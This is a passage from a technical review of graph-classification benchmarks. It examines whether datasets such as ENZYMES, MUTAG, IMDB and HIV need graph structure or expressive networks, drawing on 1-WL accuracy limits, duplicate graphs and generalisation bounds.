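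With two classes, each term simplifies to $2|\delta|(1-R^*)/R^*$. If a baseline scores 80% and a GNN 90%, the term is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.05$. If they score 50% and 60%, the term is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5/0.5 = 0.20$. The same ten-point gap counts four times as much on the harder dataset because Li and colleagues think better methods have more room to improve there.

The paper contradicts itself on how the number of classes affects effectiveness. It first states that, with equal accuracies, the dataset with fewer classes has the higher effectiveness, and then that a dataset with more classes does. The formula supports only the first statement, because it divides by $(|Y|-1)^2/|Y|$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 8.1 for ten. Accuracies of 80% and 90% therefore give an effectiveness of 0.05 with two classes but only 0.003 with ten.

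This can produce odd rankings. PPA has a larger structural gap than REDDIT-BINARY (57 points against 31), but a smaller structural term (0.16 against 0.44) because it has 37 classes.

The formula has other weaknesses as a measure of separating power:

- It ignores the direction of the gap. On DD, the structure-blind baseline beats the best GNN by 3.9 points, and this raises the score as much as if the GNN had won with the two accuracies swapped.
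- It doesn't include the number of graphs. Identical accuracies give the same score on 188 graphs as on 45,000, although chance could more easily explain the gap on the smaller dataset.
- It treats low accuracy as room for improvement. Accuracy can also be low because the labels are noisy, and then no method can do much better. Coupette and colleagues note that a difficult dataset isn't necessarily a good one.

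The choice of performance measure can matter more than the formula. Active compounds are rare in HIV, so a model that calls every compound inactive is right about 96.5% of the time. Every method except the graph kernels scored between 96.5% and 96.9%, so the dataset seems to have almost no separating power when measured by accuracy. ROC-AUC doesn't reward calling every compound inactive, since it depends only on how the model ranks the compounds. When Li and colleagues used it instead of accuracy, the effectiveness of HIV rose from nearly zero to 0.4.

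When Coupette and colleagues removed the edges from the graphs of the same compounds, GIN's accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 96.3%, but its ROC-AUC fell from 77.7% to 59.0%.

### Why ENZYMES gives opposite answers

The structure-blind baseline beat GIN on ENZYMES by 5.6 points in Errica and colleagues' study. It lost to GIN by 12.1 points in Li and colleagues' study, even though the two studies used closely related evaluation frameworks.

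The most likely reason is that the two papers used different node features. Li and colleagues list three features per node, which matches the three node types in this dataset. Errica and colleagues added 18 measurements for each node.

| Study | Node features | Baseline | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 types | 29.7 | 41.8 |
| Errica and colleagues | 3 types and 18 measurements | 65.2 | 59.6 |

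The six classes are equally common, so guessing gives 16.7% accuracy. When the only node features are the three node types, the baseline uses the number of helices, sheets and turns in a protein. These counts are only weakly related to the type of reaction the enzyme catalyses, and the way the elements connect adds useful information. The 18 measurements describe each element in much more detail. Adding them raised the baseline's accuracy by 35.5 points and GIN's by only 17.8.

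A third study supports this explanation. Coupette and colleagues used ENZYMES with the 18 extra features, and their best networks reached 57.2% with the edges and 61.5% without. The baselines in the first two studies also differed in design. For ENZYMES, Errica and colleagues' version transforms each node's features before adding them up. But this difference can't explain the low score in Li and colleagues' study, because with three node types, the counts already contain all the information about a graph that a structure-blind model can use. The cleanest test would be to run both sets of features through the same code.

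Whether a benchmark requires the graph therefore depends on its features as well as its graphs and labels. Two papers that report results on "ENZYMES" may have tested quite different things if they used different features.

### Removing or scrambling one part of the data

Coupette and colleagues compare a dataset with altered versions of itself. Their framework, RINGS, changes either the structure or the features and leaves the other part alone. They can remove all edges, connect every pair of nodes, or replace the edges with random ones. On the feature side, they can give each node a unique identifier or random numbers in place of its real features. (They also define a version with identical features for all nodes, but the networks could not train on it.)

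The first of their two measures, performance separability, is whether networks do worse on the altered versions. They tuned GCN, GIN and GAT separately on each version of 13 datasets. For each version, they retrained the best network 100 times with different splits and random seeds, then tested whether the distributions of scores differed between versions. If networks score no better on the original data than on a version without edges, the edges probably add no useful information beyond what is in the features.

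The table shows the highest mean accuracy among the three architectures, in percent. The last column gives the recommendation based on both of the framework's measures. "Realign" means keeping the graphs but finding a more suitable task or better features.

| Dataset | Original | No edges | Random edges | Node identifiers instead of features | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 67.0 | keep |
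| MUTAG | 76.7 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 84.2 | realign |
| DD | 69.1 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 73.1 | realign |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 78.1 | 56.4 | 79.4 | 82.3 | realign |
| ENZYMES | 57.2 | 61.5 | 44.8 | 41.4 | deprecate |
| PROTEINS | 60.3 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 72.3 | deprecate |
| COLLAB | 82.7 | 75.3 | 79.7 | 71.2 | deprecate |
| IMDB-BINARY | 73.2 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 | deprecate |

Only NCI1, COLLAB and the HIV dataset met the framework's standard for a task that needs both features and structure. Coupette and colleagues also recommend keeping Peptides, a newer dataset that nearly met the standard. They would realign AIDS and a multi-class REDDIT dataset, and deprecate IMDB-MULTI.

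COLLAB passed this first test but still received a "deprecate" because of the second measure, mode complementarity. It ignores the labels and compares the distances between nodes in the graph with the distances between their features. For a graph with $n$ nodes,

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big|D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j)\big|,$$

where $D_S$ is a distance based on how a random process spreads along the edges, and $D_F$ is the ordinary distance between feature vectors. Both are scaled so that their largest value is 1. A value near 0 means that the structure and the features place the nodes in nearly the same arrangement, so one adds little to the other.

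A related score, diversity, is computed from the structure or the features alone. If $m$ is the mean scaled distance between two nodes, diversity is $1-|1-2m|$. It is highest when $m$ is 0.5 and zero when all nodes are identical or all are equally far apart. In nitrobenzene, 20 of the 36 pairs of atoms are of different types, so $m=0.56$ and the feature diversity is 0.89.

COLLAB's average diversity is only 0.30 for structure and 0.27 for features. Each graph is one researcher's network of co-authors, so no two nodes are more than two steps apart, and the only node features are degrees. IMDB has the same design. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but removing the edges from COLLAB still lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. That drop is more direct evidence about whether models benefit from edges than the low diversity is.

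Useful features can also have low diversity. DD scores 0.13 for features, which Coupette and colleagues attribute to a lack of node features in the original data, but Errica and colleagues used 89 node types on DD. If most nodes are one of the 20 common amino acids in their usual proportions, two random nodes differ about 94% of the time, which gives a diversity of 0.12. A low score is therefore expected for amino-acid types, and a model that ignores graph structure reached 78.4% with them.

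### How far to trust the RINGS recommendations

Some of the networks in these experiments had low accuracy. The GNN without edges, which is essentially a structure-blind model, reached only 56.3% on NCI1 and 67.8% on DD, while Errica and colleagues' baseline reached 69.8% and 78.4%. On PROTEINS with the original data, the best network scored 60.3%, barely more than it would by predicting "enzyme" every time. These accuracies may be low because Coupette and colleagues chose settings by ROC-AUC instead. On that measure, networks with and without edges still tied on PROTEINS, at about 78%.

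The result for REDDIT-BINARY is the least convincing. Coupette and colleagues classify its structure as uninformative because random edges did slightly better than the real ones in their RINGS experiments. But with the real edges, GIN reached 87.0% in Errica and colleagues' study and 89.1% in Li and colleagues', both higher than on any version of the dataset in RINGS. The poor RINGS result on the original data probably reflects how the networks trained.

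Random edges also leave some structural information in the social datasets, because the node features are still the degrees from the original graph. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, point out a tacit assumption in graph learning that node features describe only individual nodes. Degrees break this assumption because they count each node's edges.

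Finally, the 100 runs all reuse the same graphs, so on a dataset as small as MUTAG, a significant difference between two versions may not carry over to new compounds. The conclusions that several studies share are the most reliable. Edges help on NCI1 in all three studies, and they don't help on ENZYMES once the 18 measurements are available.

### Needing the graph is not the same as needing an expressive network

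Even a dataset on which every GNN beats the baseline may not separate GNNs from each other. Suppose the label is whether a compound contains a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. A structure-blind model can't reliably predict this label, because the oxygens might be bonded to other atoms. But one round of message passing is enough, and a network far less expressive than GIN can solve the task.

*How Much Does Message Passing Matter?* (2026) provides an example from graph regression, where models predict a number for each graph. The graphs in its NB-101 dataset represent neural networks. When trained on half of the data, a structure-blind model scored 0.42, while models using any of eleven kinds of graph layer scored 0.89 or 0.90. Good performance clearly required the graph but hardly depended on which layer the model used.

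The results were different on HIV, where GIN reached a ROC-AUC of 77.7%, GCN 72.6% and GAT 68.9% in Coupette and colleagues' experiments. The networks differed from each other as well as from their versions without edges. GIN is the most expressive of the three, but that may not be why it leads. For expressiveness to explain the lead, the dataset would have to contain pairs of compounds with different labels that GIN can separate and the others can't.

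## Do the datasets contain graphs that only a more expressive network can tell apart?

If a dataset contains graphs with different labels that a network can't tell apart, the network must misclassify some of them, while a more expressive network might classify them correctly. Researchers can look for such graphs without training a network. Zopf checked 11 TU datasets and found that 1-WL separates almost all graphs with different labels, except for exact duplicates, which no network can separate.

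### Computing the limit

Zopf's audit computes the highest accuracy that any model limited by 1-WL could reach on a dataset:

1. Run 1-WL on every graph for a fixed number of rounds and record the colour counts.
2. Group the graphs with equal colour counts. A model limited by 1-WL has to give the whole group one label.
3. Predict the most common label in each group.
4. Count the graphs with a different label as errors.

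If group $g$ contains $n_{g,c}$ graphs with label $c$, the limit for a dataset of $N$ graphs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}\max_{c}\, n_{g,c}.$$

This example uses five invented graphs without node features, each labelled "yes" or "no". After one round of colour refinement, a node's colour stands for its number of neighbours, and further rounds don't change the groups.

| Graph | Colour counts | True label | Prediction |
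|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of six nodes | six nodes with 2 neighbours | yes | yes |
| Two triangles | six nodes with 2 neighbours | no | yes |
| Path of four nodes | two with 1, two with 2 | yes | yes |
| Path of four nodes | two with 1, two with 2 | no | yes |
| Star of four nodes | three with 1, one with 3 | no | no |

The ring and the triangles form one group, and the two paths form another. Each group has one "yes" and one "no", so whichever label we predict for a group, we misclassify one of its graphs. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%.

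A more expressive network could tell the ring from the triangles, which would raise the limit to 80%. It could not go higher, because the two paths are the same graph with different labels. This limit is the dataset's label ceiling, the highest accuracy possible when identical graphs carry different labels.

Zopf also reports the share of graphs that 1-WL identifies, meaning that no other graph in the dataset has the same colour counts. This share leaves out graphs with exact duplicates. In the example, the ring, the triangles and the star have no duplicate, but 1-WL identifies only the star.

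### Results for 11 datasets

The table gives Zopf's results in percent. The "node types only" column gives the limit before any message passing. For the social datasets, which have no node types, this limit depends only on the number of nodes.

| Dataset | Graphs without a duplicate | Identified after three rounds | Limit, node types only | Limit, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 87 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
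| ENZYMES | 98 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| PROTEINS | 94 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 99.7 |
| DD | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NCI1 | 97 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 99.8 |
| NCI109 | 97 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 99.9 |
| COLLAB | 78 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 98.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 42 | 100.0 | 60.6 | 88.6 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 19 | 100.0 | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 100 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 100.0 |
| REDDIT-MULTI5K | 100 | 100.0 | 55.2 | 100.0 |

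Three rounds of 1-WL identified every non-duplicated graph in 10 of the 11 datasets. The exception is MUTAG. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that 164 of its compounds have no duplicate and that 1-WL identified 158 of them. The other six don't lower the limit, because they share colour counts only with compounds that have the same label. After one round, 1-WL identified only 32.3% of MUTAG's non-duplicated compounds, but the limit was already 95.7%.

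These limits apply to GIN and other networks that match 1-WL. Weaker networks such as GCN could have lower limits. Zopf did not calculate these, but trained one-layer networks on the full datasets, and their training accuracy gives a lower bound on their limits. GCN reached 100% on DD and 97.3% on NCI1, close to GIN's 100% and 99.3%. On ENZYMES, GCN reached 90.7% and GIN 99.5%, a difference that could come from either expressiveness or training. The 100% listed for GIN on MUTAG looks wrong because it is above the 95.7% limit for one round, so GIN presumably had more layers or extra information such as bond types.

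### Why the IMDB limits are low

The accuracy limits for the two IMDB datasets are low because some isomorphic graphs have different labels, not because 1-WL is too weak. Subramonian and colleagues repeated the calculation with groups of isomorphic graphs instead of 1-WL groups and got the same limits to two decimals, 88.60% for IMDB-BINARY and 63.27% for IMDB-MULTI. Even a network that could separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs would therefore misclassify at least 114 of the 1,000 graphs in IMDB-BINARY and 551 of the 1,500 in IMDB-MULTI.

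This holds for any deterministic model, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. (Cross-validation trains ten models, which could by luck give identical graphs different labels in different folds.)

Duplicates are common in these datasets because the graphs are small and have no node features. An edge joins two actors who appeared in the same film. If a graph comes from a single film, all its actors are joined to each other, so it is identical to any other single-film graph with the same number of actors, whatever the genre.

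The ceilings are probably still too high, because the calculation treats every graph without a duplicate as perfectly predictable. A model can correctly classify at most 80.3% of the 579 graphs in IMDB-BINARY that have duplicates, and at most 54.5% of the 1,212 in IMDB-MULTI. GIN's best-epoch scores on the full datasets were 75.1% and 52.3%. If graphs without a duplicate are about as hard to classify as the others, there is almost no room for improvement on IMDB-MULTI. However, graphs without a duplicate tend to be larger, so they may contain more information about the genre.

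### Duplicates in both training and test data

Duplicates cause a different problem when one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, because a model can get the test graph right by remembering its label. Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019), in *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, looked for duplicates in 54 datasets. In more than 80% of the datasets, at least a tenth of the graphs had a duplicate if node types were ignored. Taking node types into account removed many of these matches. In MUTAG, the share of compounds with a duplicate fell from 42% to 19%, and no duplicates with conflicting labels remained. (Subramonian and colleagues' count for MUTAG is lower, at 13%.)

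If a share $w$ of the test graphs also occurs in the training set, test accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}} = w\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{seen}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}},$$

where only the second term measures generalisation. To see how much the first term could add, Ivanov and colleagues let GIN and two graph kernels copy the label of an identical training graph. They first did this only where all copies of a graph had the same label. Accuracy rose by up to 4.5 points, for example from 86.2% to 90.7% for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel on MUTAG. They concluded that duplicates can inflate accuracy by as much as 5%.

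That result is better read as a worst case than as an estimate of the bias in published scores. Checking that all copies of a graph agree requires the test graph's own label, so the rule was right on every graph whose label it copied. When the models copied labels for all duplicates, GIN improved on only one of the six datasets, MUTAG, and got slightly worse on PROTEINS.

Even so, Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2024) report in *Rethinking graph classification problem in presence of isomorphism* that removing duplicated graphs from the test set can substantially change the ranking of models.

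The 2019 paper also provides cleaned datasets, which keep one copy of each graph if all its copies have the same label and none if the labels conflict. This removes the label ceiling but leaves fewer graphs, shrinking IMDB-BINARY from 1,000 to 493 and IMDB-MULTI from 1,500 to 321. If two networks classify 10% of the graphs differently, the smallest reliably detectable accuracy gap on IMDB-MULTI grows from 2.3 points to 4.9. The cleaning also ignores node types, so MUTAG loses 53 compounds, many of which a network could have told apart by their atoms.

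### What a limit of 100% means

The limit for DD would still be 100% if we assigned its labels at random. Every graph in DD is in a group of its own, so the most common label in the group is always that graph's label. The calculation amounts to a lookup table of the graphs in the dataset, which can't predict the label of a new protein.

The number of amino acids of each type is enough, in principle, to classify every graph in DD correctly, so telling the classes apart requires neither edges nor a more expressive network. But in Errica and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the same information classified only 78.4% of test graphs correctly.

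Small groups also inflate the limit. If labels were assigned by coin toss, two graphs in a group would have the same label half the time, so the expected limit for pairs would be 75%, even though a model could achieve only 50% on new graphs.

*A Survey on Graph Kernels* (2019), which includes an earlier form of this audit, gives the extreme example of a kernel that is 1 for identical graphs and 0 for all others. This kernel separates every pair of different graphs, but it is too strict for learning because it treats every new graph as equally unlike all the training graphs.

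A low limit is therefore much more informative than a high one. No model can do well on a dataset with a limit of 63.3%, whereas a limit of 100% means only that a model's errors don't come from an inability to separate the graphs in the dataset.

In all six graph-classification datasets that Subramonian and colleagues audited, including MUTAG, PROTEINS and both IMDB datasets, perfect isomorphism testing gave the same limit as three rounds of 1-WL. These datasets therefore contained no graphs with different labels that only a network more expressive than GIN could separate, so a tie between GIN and such a network on one of them is little evidence about the value of greater expressiveness. The gains of two to four points that Morris and colleagues found for their higher-order network on MUTAG and PROTEINS must also have a cause other than the ability to tell more graphs apart.

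### Are more expressive networks unnecessary?

Zopf goes further and concludes that good performance doesn't require more expressive networks, and that when these networks do generalise better, it is not because of their expressiveness. The audit doesn't establish this, because it tests only whether a network can separate the graphs in the dataset. To generalise, the network also has to learn a rule that works on other graphs.

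Suppose the label is whether a molecule contains a ring of three atoms, and no two molecules in the dataset have the same colour counts. A network limited by 1-WL could reach 100% accuracy by memorising which colour counts go with which label. A network that can count triangles could learn the actual rule, perhaps from a few examples, and apply it to new molecules. Both can separate all the graphs in the dataset, but we would expect the second to generalise better. Zopf's conclusion doesn't account for the possibility that extra expressiveness makes a useful rule easier to learn.

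There is some evidence that more expressive designs can help even when 1-WL separates almost all graphs. Cotta, Morris and Ribeiro (2021), in *Reconstruction for Powerful Graph Representations*, examined nine molecular datasets, including ZINC, Alchemy and HIV. 1-WL separated at least 99.99% of the non-isomorphic pairs in each dataset using only graph structure, without atom or bond types. Cotta and colleagues then tested subgraph methods, which run message passing on copies of each graph with some nodes deleted.

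The table compares plain GIN with versions that delete one node or about half the nodes from each copy. The ZINC and Alchemy figures are average errors, so lower is better. The HIV figures are ROC-AUC in percent.

| Dataset | Plain GIN | One node deleted | Half the nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC (error) | 0.278 ± 0.022 | 0.209 ± 0.009 | 0.548 ± 0.006 |
| Alchemy (error) | 0.185 ± 0.022 | 0.160 ± 0.003 | 0.238 ± 0.011 |
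| HIV (ROC-AUC) | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 76.3 ± 1.4 | 68.4 ± 1.2 |

Deleting one node reduced the error on ZINC by a quarter. The gain on HIV is small compared with the variation between runs. The same change made PNA, another message-passing network, slightly worse on HIV (from 79.1 to 77.9).

Cotta and colleagues suggest that if deleting a few nodes usually leaves a graph's label unchanged, averaging over the altered copies makes the training signal less noisy, much as adding slightly altered examples would. This explanation doesn't depend on separating more graphs, so it supports Zopf's point that such gains can have other causes. But the results don't show which cause was responsible, and the better-performing networks were still the more expressive ones. The results are a reason to keep testing such designs, even on datasets where 1-WL separates nearly every pair of graphs.

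### Newer and larger molecule collections

1-WL could separate 99.99% of the pairs in the HIV dataset and still fail on more than 80,000, because the dataset's 41,127 compounds form about 846 million pairs. Adding atom and bond types would probably let 1-WL separate many of these pairs.

In *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output*, Naik and Krishnan (2026) ran 1-WL with atom and bond types on 232,191 molecules from MOSES, a collection of drug-like compounds. It told every molecule apart, so the 1-WL limit for any classification task on these molecules would be 100%. However, they excluded molecules with fused aromatic rings, which are common in MUTAG, because the method they were studying could not handle them.

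1-WL does fail on some real molecules. Naik and Krishnan searched all graphs with up to seven atoms and found six pairs of different molecules that 1-WL can't separate. One pair is dicyclopropylamine and 7-azabicyclo[2.2.1]heptane. If hydrogens are left out, both have a nitrogen bonded to two carbons. Each of these carbons is bonded to two outer carbons, and the four outer carbons are bonded to each other in two pairs.

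In dicyclopropylamine, the two outer carbons in each pair are attached to the same inner carbon, forming two three-atom rings. In the other molecule, each pair forms a bridge between the two inner carbons, which makes larger rings. Every atom has the same kinds of neighbours in both molecules, so 1-WL gives them equal colour counts, as it does for the six-node ring and the two triangles. No plain message-passing network can predict different properties for these two compounds from atom and bond types alone. But this would noticeably affect average accuracy only if a dataset contained many such pairs with different labels.

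### What researchers expect from expressiveness

Subramonian and colleagues also surveyed 18 graph-learning practitioners, 14 of whom had experience proving results about expressive power. The respondents rated the relevance of expressive power to real-world tasks at 3.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave generalisation a higher priority (5.0) than expressive power (4.2). They thought 1-WL colours are only sometimes enough for common graph tasks (3.1), whereas in the audit they were enough, in the lookup-table sense, for almost all the benchmarks.

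The respondents also disagreed about what expressive power means. Ten said it includes giving similar graphs proportionately similar representations, and eight said it doesn't. The sample is too small to show how common each view is. But the disagreement matters for benchmarks, because 1-WL determines only whether two representations can differ, not by how much.

Subramonian and colleagues infer from the audit that generalisation and the capacity of the final classifier limit accuracy on these benchmarks, not expressiveness. They note that the 1-WL groups have almost no mutual information with the labels after a correction for chance. This is weak support, because when most groups contain a single graph, the correction removes nearly all the information, however well the graphs predict the labels. Their inference also ignores noisy labels. If a laboratory recorded the wrong result for a compound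 without a duplicate, the audit would still count that compound as perfectly predictable.

Subramonian and colleagues recommend more rigorous benchmarks for expressiveness, designed around what a particular task requires. *Graph Kernels* (2020) had earlier made a similar case for kernels, the older methods. It judged many of the datasets then in use insufficient to show whether a kernel is expressive, and called for harder, more diverse ones.

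## Do differences appear when the training set grows?

A more expressive network may need more examples before its extra power improves its predictions. If so, it would perform about as well as simpler networks on small datasets and better on larger ones. Theory gives some reason to expect this, and a few experiments are consistent with it, but most of those experiments changed other things along with the amount of training data.

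### Why separating more graphs makes memorising easier

A network must give the same output for any two graphs it can't separate, which limits the labels it can memorise. If we replaced every training label with a coin toss, a network that separates all the graphs could in principle fit the labels perfectly, but one that merges the graphs into a few large groups couldn't, because each group would almost certainly contain both labels.

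Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, turn this idea into a bound. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best network of a given architecture matches coin-toss labels on average. It is close to 0 if even the best network does little better than chance, and 1 if some network can always match them perfectly. If 1-WL sorts $m$ training graphs into $p$ groups with equal colour counts, then for any message-passing network with outputs between −1 and 1,

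$$\text{Rademacher complexity} \le \sqrt{\frac{p}{m}}.$$

When coin tosses assign the labels in a group of $n$ graphs, one label typically leads by about $\sqrt{n}$. A network does best by predicting that label for the whole group, and its gain equals the lead. Over $p$ groups with $m$ graphs in total, these gains add up to at most about $\sqrt{pm}$, and dividing by $m$ gives the bound $\sqrt{p/m}$. With high probability, the average loss on new graphs exceeds the training loss by at most a constant multiple of this complexity, plus a term that shrinks as $m$ grows.

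For example, if 10,000 graphs fall into 100 groups, the complexity is at most 0.1. A more expressive architecture that splits the same graphs into 2,500 groups raises the bound to 0.5. Lowering the bound to 0.1 again would then take 250,000 graphs.

Carrasco and colleagues conclude that greater expressiveness increases the risk of overfitting. But a weaker guarantee doesn't imply a worse network, and they left experiments to future work. Their bound also hardly distinguishes between architectures on the TU datasets. About 97% of the compounds in NCI1 have no duplicate, and 1-WL puts each of these in its own group. The bound is therefore at least 0.98, and a more expressive network can raise it only to 1. Adding molecules might not lower the bound, because nearly every new molecule would add a group.

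An experiment in *Graph Representational Learning* confirms that plain message-passing networks can already memorise small datasets. It replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones in three TU datasets of 405 to 4,337 molecules. When every label was random, a four-layer network still reached 99% training accuracy, although this took moderately more epochs, and its test accuracy fell to chance. These networks could fit any labels, so how well they generalised depended on how the real labels related to the graphs.

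### When extra distinctions help

Franks and colleagues consider how far apart the graphs are, as well as whether a model can separate them. They represent each graph as a vector, such as its 1-WL colour counts. Let $r$ be the radius of a ball containing all the vectors, and let the margin $\lambda$ be half the distance between the regions the two classes occupy. They prove that the largest number of graphs a classifier with this margin can label in every possible way grows in proportion to $r^2/\lambda^2$. The classifier can therefore memorise less when this ratio is smaller, however many colours there are.

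Finer colours therefore improve the guarantee if they push the two classes apart, and weaken it if they mainly push apart graphs with the same label. For one kernel, Franks and colleagues prove that the margin grows whenever the smallest increase in squared distance between classes exceeds the largest increase within a class.

They also built a task in which 1-WL separates every pair of graphs, but a plain message-passing network can't learn a rule that works on new graphs. Its test accuracy was 48–49% on graphs with 16 to 128 nodes. When they marked the nodes in a particular small subgraph, accuracy rose to 100%. The task is artificial, but it is a counterexample to Zopf's conclusion that more expressive networks are unnecessary when 1-WL separates the graphs in a dataset.

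Results on real data were mixed. Franks and colleagues gave the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel information about which nodes belong to short cycles, and tested four versions with maximum cycle lengths from three to six. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ranges across the four versions.

| Dataset | Training, plain kernel | Training, with cycles | Test, plain kernel | Test, with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
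| MUTAG | 88.9 | 88.1–92.2 | 83.7 | 83.0–84.7 |
| ENZYMES | 90.4 | 96.5–97.5 | 34.1 | 37.9–40.6 |
| PROTEINS | 79.9 | 89.1–92.1 | 68.1 | 63.6–65.3 |

On PROTEINS, the cycles improved the fit to the training graphs but lowered test accuracy. The margin also shrank, from 0.090 to between 0.050 and 0.078, as the theory predicts. On ENZYMES, test accuracy rose although the margin was slightly smaller, so the margin doesn't explain that gain. The theory assumes that the two classes are completely separable, but these kernels misclassified some training graphs, so it applies only loosely here.

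A third kernel in the same experiment is exactly as expressive as the plain one but compares colour counts differently. It scored 73.9% on PROTEINS test graphs, 5.8 points more than the plain kernel. On this dataset, changing how the counts were compared made a bigger difference than adding cycles.

### A bound that includes the training set

*Graph Representational Learning* has a bound in which both the number of training graphs and their similarity to the test graphs appear. In simplified form, with high probability,

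$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{M}{N^{2\alpha}} + C\,\xi\right), \qquad \alpha < \tfrac14.$$

Here the training error also counts graphs that the network classifies correctly but only narrowly. $N$ is the number of training graphs, and $M$ grows with the width of the network and the size of its weights. $\xi$ is the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. $C$ reflects how quickly the probability of a label can change with distance. The bound assumes that similar graphs tend to have the same label.

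If a network uses features irrelevant to the label, graphs can only move further apart, so $\xi$ stays the same or grows. A network without the relevant features avoids any such increase but may have a higher training error. The bound therefore favours a network that makes exactly the distinctions the task requires.

A larger training set lowers the first term and either reduces $\xi$ or leaves it unchanged. But the first term falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes more than four times as many graphs. The bound is useful only for predicting the direction of an effect, because its values on real data were around 10,000 and an error rate can't exceed 1. One such prediction held on six TU datasets, where GIN was less accurate on test graphs further from the training set.

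*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about networks trained to carry out algorithms such as finding shortest paths. Its theory guarantees that a network will learn an algorithm only if the network can represent it, the training graphs cover the range of possible inputs, and a penalty stops the network's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs. The variety of the training graphs can therefore matter as much as their number.

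### A synthetic test of too much expressiveness

*Graph Representational Learning* tested its theory on 3,000 random graphs with 35 to 55 nodes. The label was whether a graph had more short cycles (three or four nodes) than the median. The count included only cycles in a cycle basis, a set of cycles from which all the others can be built.

The table shows results, in percentages, for one-layer networks on graphs in which each pair of nodes had a 10% chance of being joined. The networks with cycle counts received them as node features. The last three networks are generally more expressive designs.

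| Network | Test, best validation epoch | Test, last epoch | Training, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 87.4 | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 3 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 99.6 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Subgraph network | 87.1 | 86.2 | 98.9 |
| Local higher-order network | 87.1 | 85.4 | 99.0 |
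| Stronger local higher-order network | 86.5 | 84.5 | 98.7 |

All seven networks fitted the training graphs almost perfectly, but only the two with counts of four-node cycles did well on new graphs. The network with counts of cycles up to length seven was slightly less accurate, which fits the idea that irrelevant distinctions reduce accuracy.

The team concluded that matching a network to the task matters more than making it as expressive as possible. This is reasonable, but the best network had an unusual advantage because its counts came from a cycle basis, as the labels did. When the team instead supplied counts of all cycles up to length four, accuracy at the best validation epoch was 87.8%, barely above the plain network. Most of the best network's gain therefore came from receiving almost exactly the number that determined the label.

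The choice of epoch also affected the ranking. The subgraph network led the plain one by 1.3 points at the last epoch but trailed by 0.3 at the best validation epoch. On two other kinds of random graph, it trailed by 0.7 points on one and led by 0.3 on the other at the last epoch, so it had no consistent advantage. The team used only one training-set size, so we don't know whether the more expressive networks would have learned to count the cycles from more examples.

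### A more expressive network on five molecule datasets

*Graph convolutions that can finally model local structure* (Brossard, Frigo and Dehaene, 2020) compares networks on datasets of very different sizes. The paper proposes GINE+, which addresses a weakness of ordinary message passing. In a ring of four carbons, both neighbours of an atom are bonded to the atom opposite. After two rounds of ordinary message passing, the first atom's state reflects two paths of two bonds, but not whether they lead to the same atom.

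GINE+ also adds up the states of all atoms exactly two or three bonds away, counting each atom once. This lets it separate the six-node ring from the two triangles, because each node in the ring has two nodes at distance two, while nodes in the triangles have none. For distant atoms, GINE+ uses states from earlier layers, so an atom's state after two layers still depends only on atoms within two bonds. The change increased computing time by 3–15% and the number of parameters by less than 1%.

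The network that came closest to it was GINE, a version of GIN that uses bond types. Both networks had a virtual node, an extra node connected to all the others. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, in percent. The scores are ROC-AUC for Tox21, ToxCast and HIV. For MUV and PCBA, where active compounds are rarer, they are areas under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.2% on MUV and 1.4% on PCBA. The last two columns show the results after Brossard and colleagues added PCBA to the training data.

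| Dataset | Compounds | Active in at least one test | GINE | GINE+ | GINE, PCBA added | GINE+, PCBA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUV | 93,087 | 471 | 10.7 ± 4.4 | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 11.7 ± 2.0 | 11.9 ± 1.2 |
| Tox21 | 7,831 | 2,872 | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 88.1 ± 0.5 | 88.3 ± 0.4 |
| ToxCast | 8,576 | 6,186 | 74.9 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 0.8 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| HIV | 41,127 | 1,443 | 77.1 ± 1.5 | 76.6 ± 1.4 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 79.2 ± 0.9 |
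| PCBA | 437,929 | 184,126 | 27.0 ± 0.2 | 29.2 ± 0.2 | – | – |

On PCBA, GINE+ led by 2.2 points, far more than the variation between runs. On the four smaller datasets, it tied with GINE or did slightly worse. Brossard and colleagues think the smaller datasets are easier to overfit, so GINE+ memorised them with its extra power. They point out that the total number of compounds can be misleading. MUV has 93,087, but a network can fit the training data by memorising the 471 active ones.

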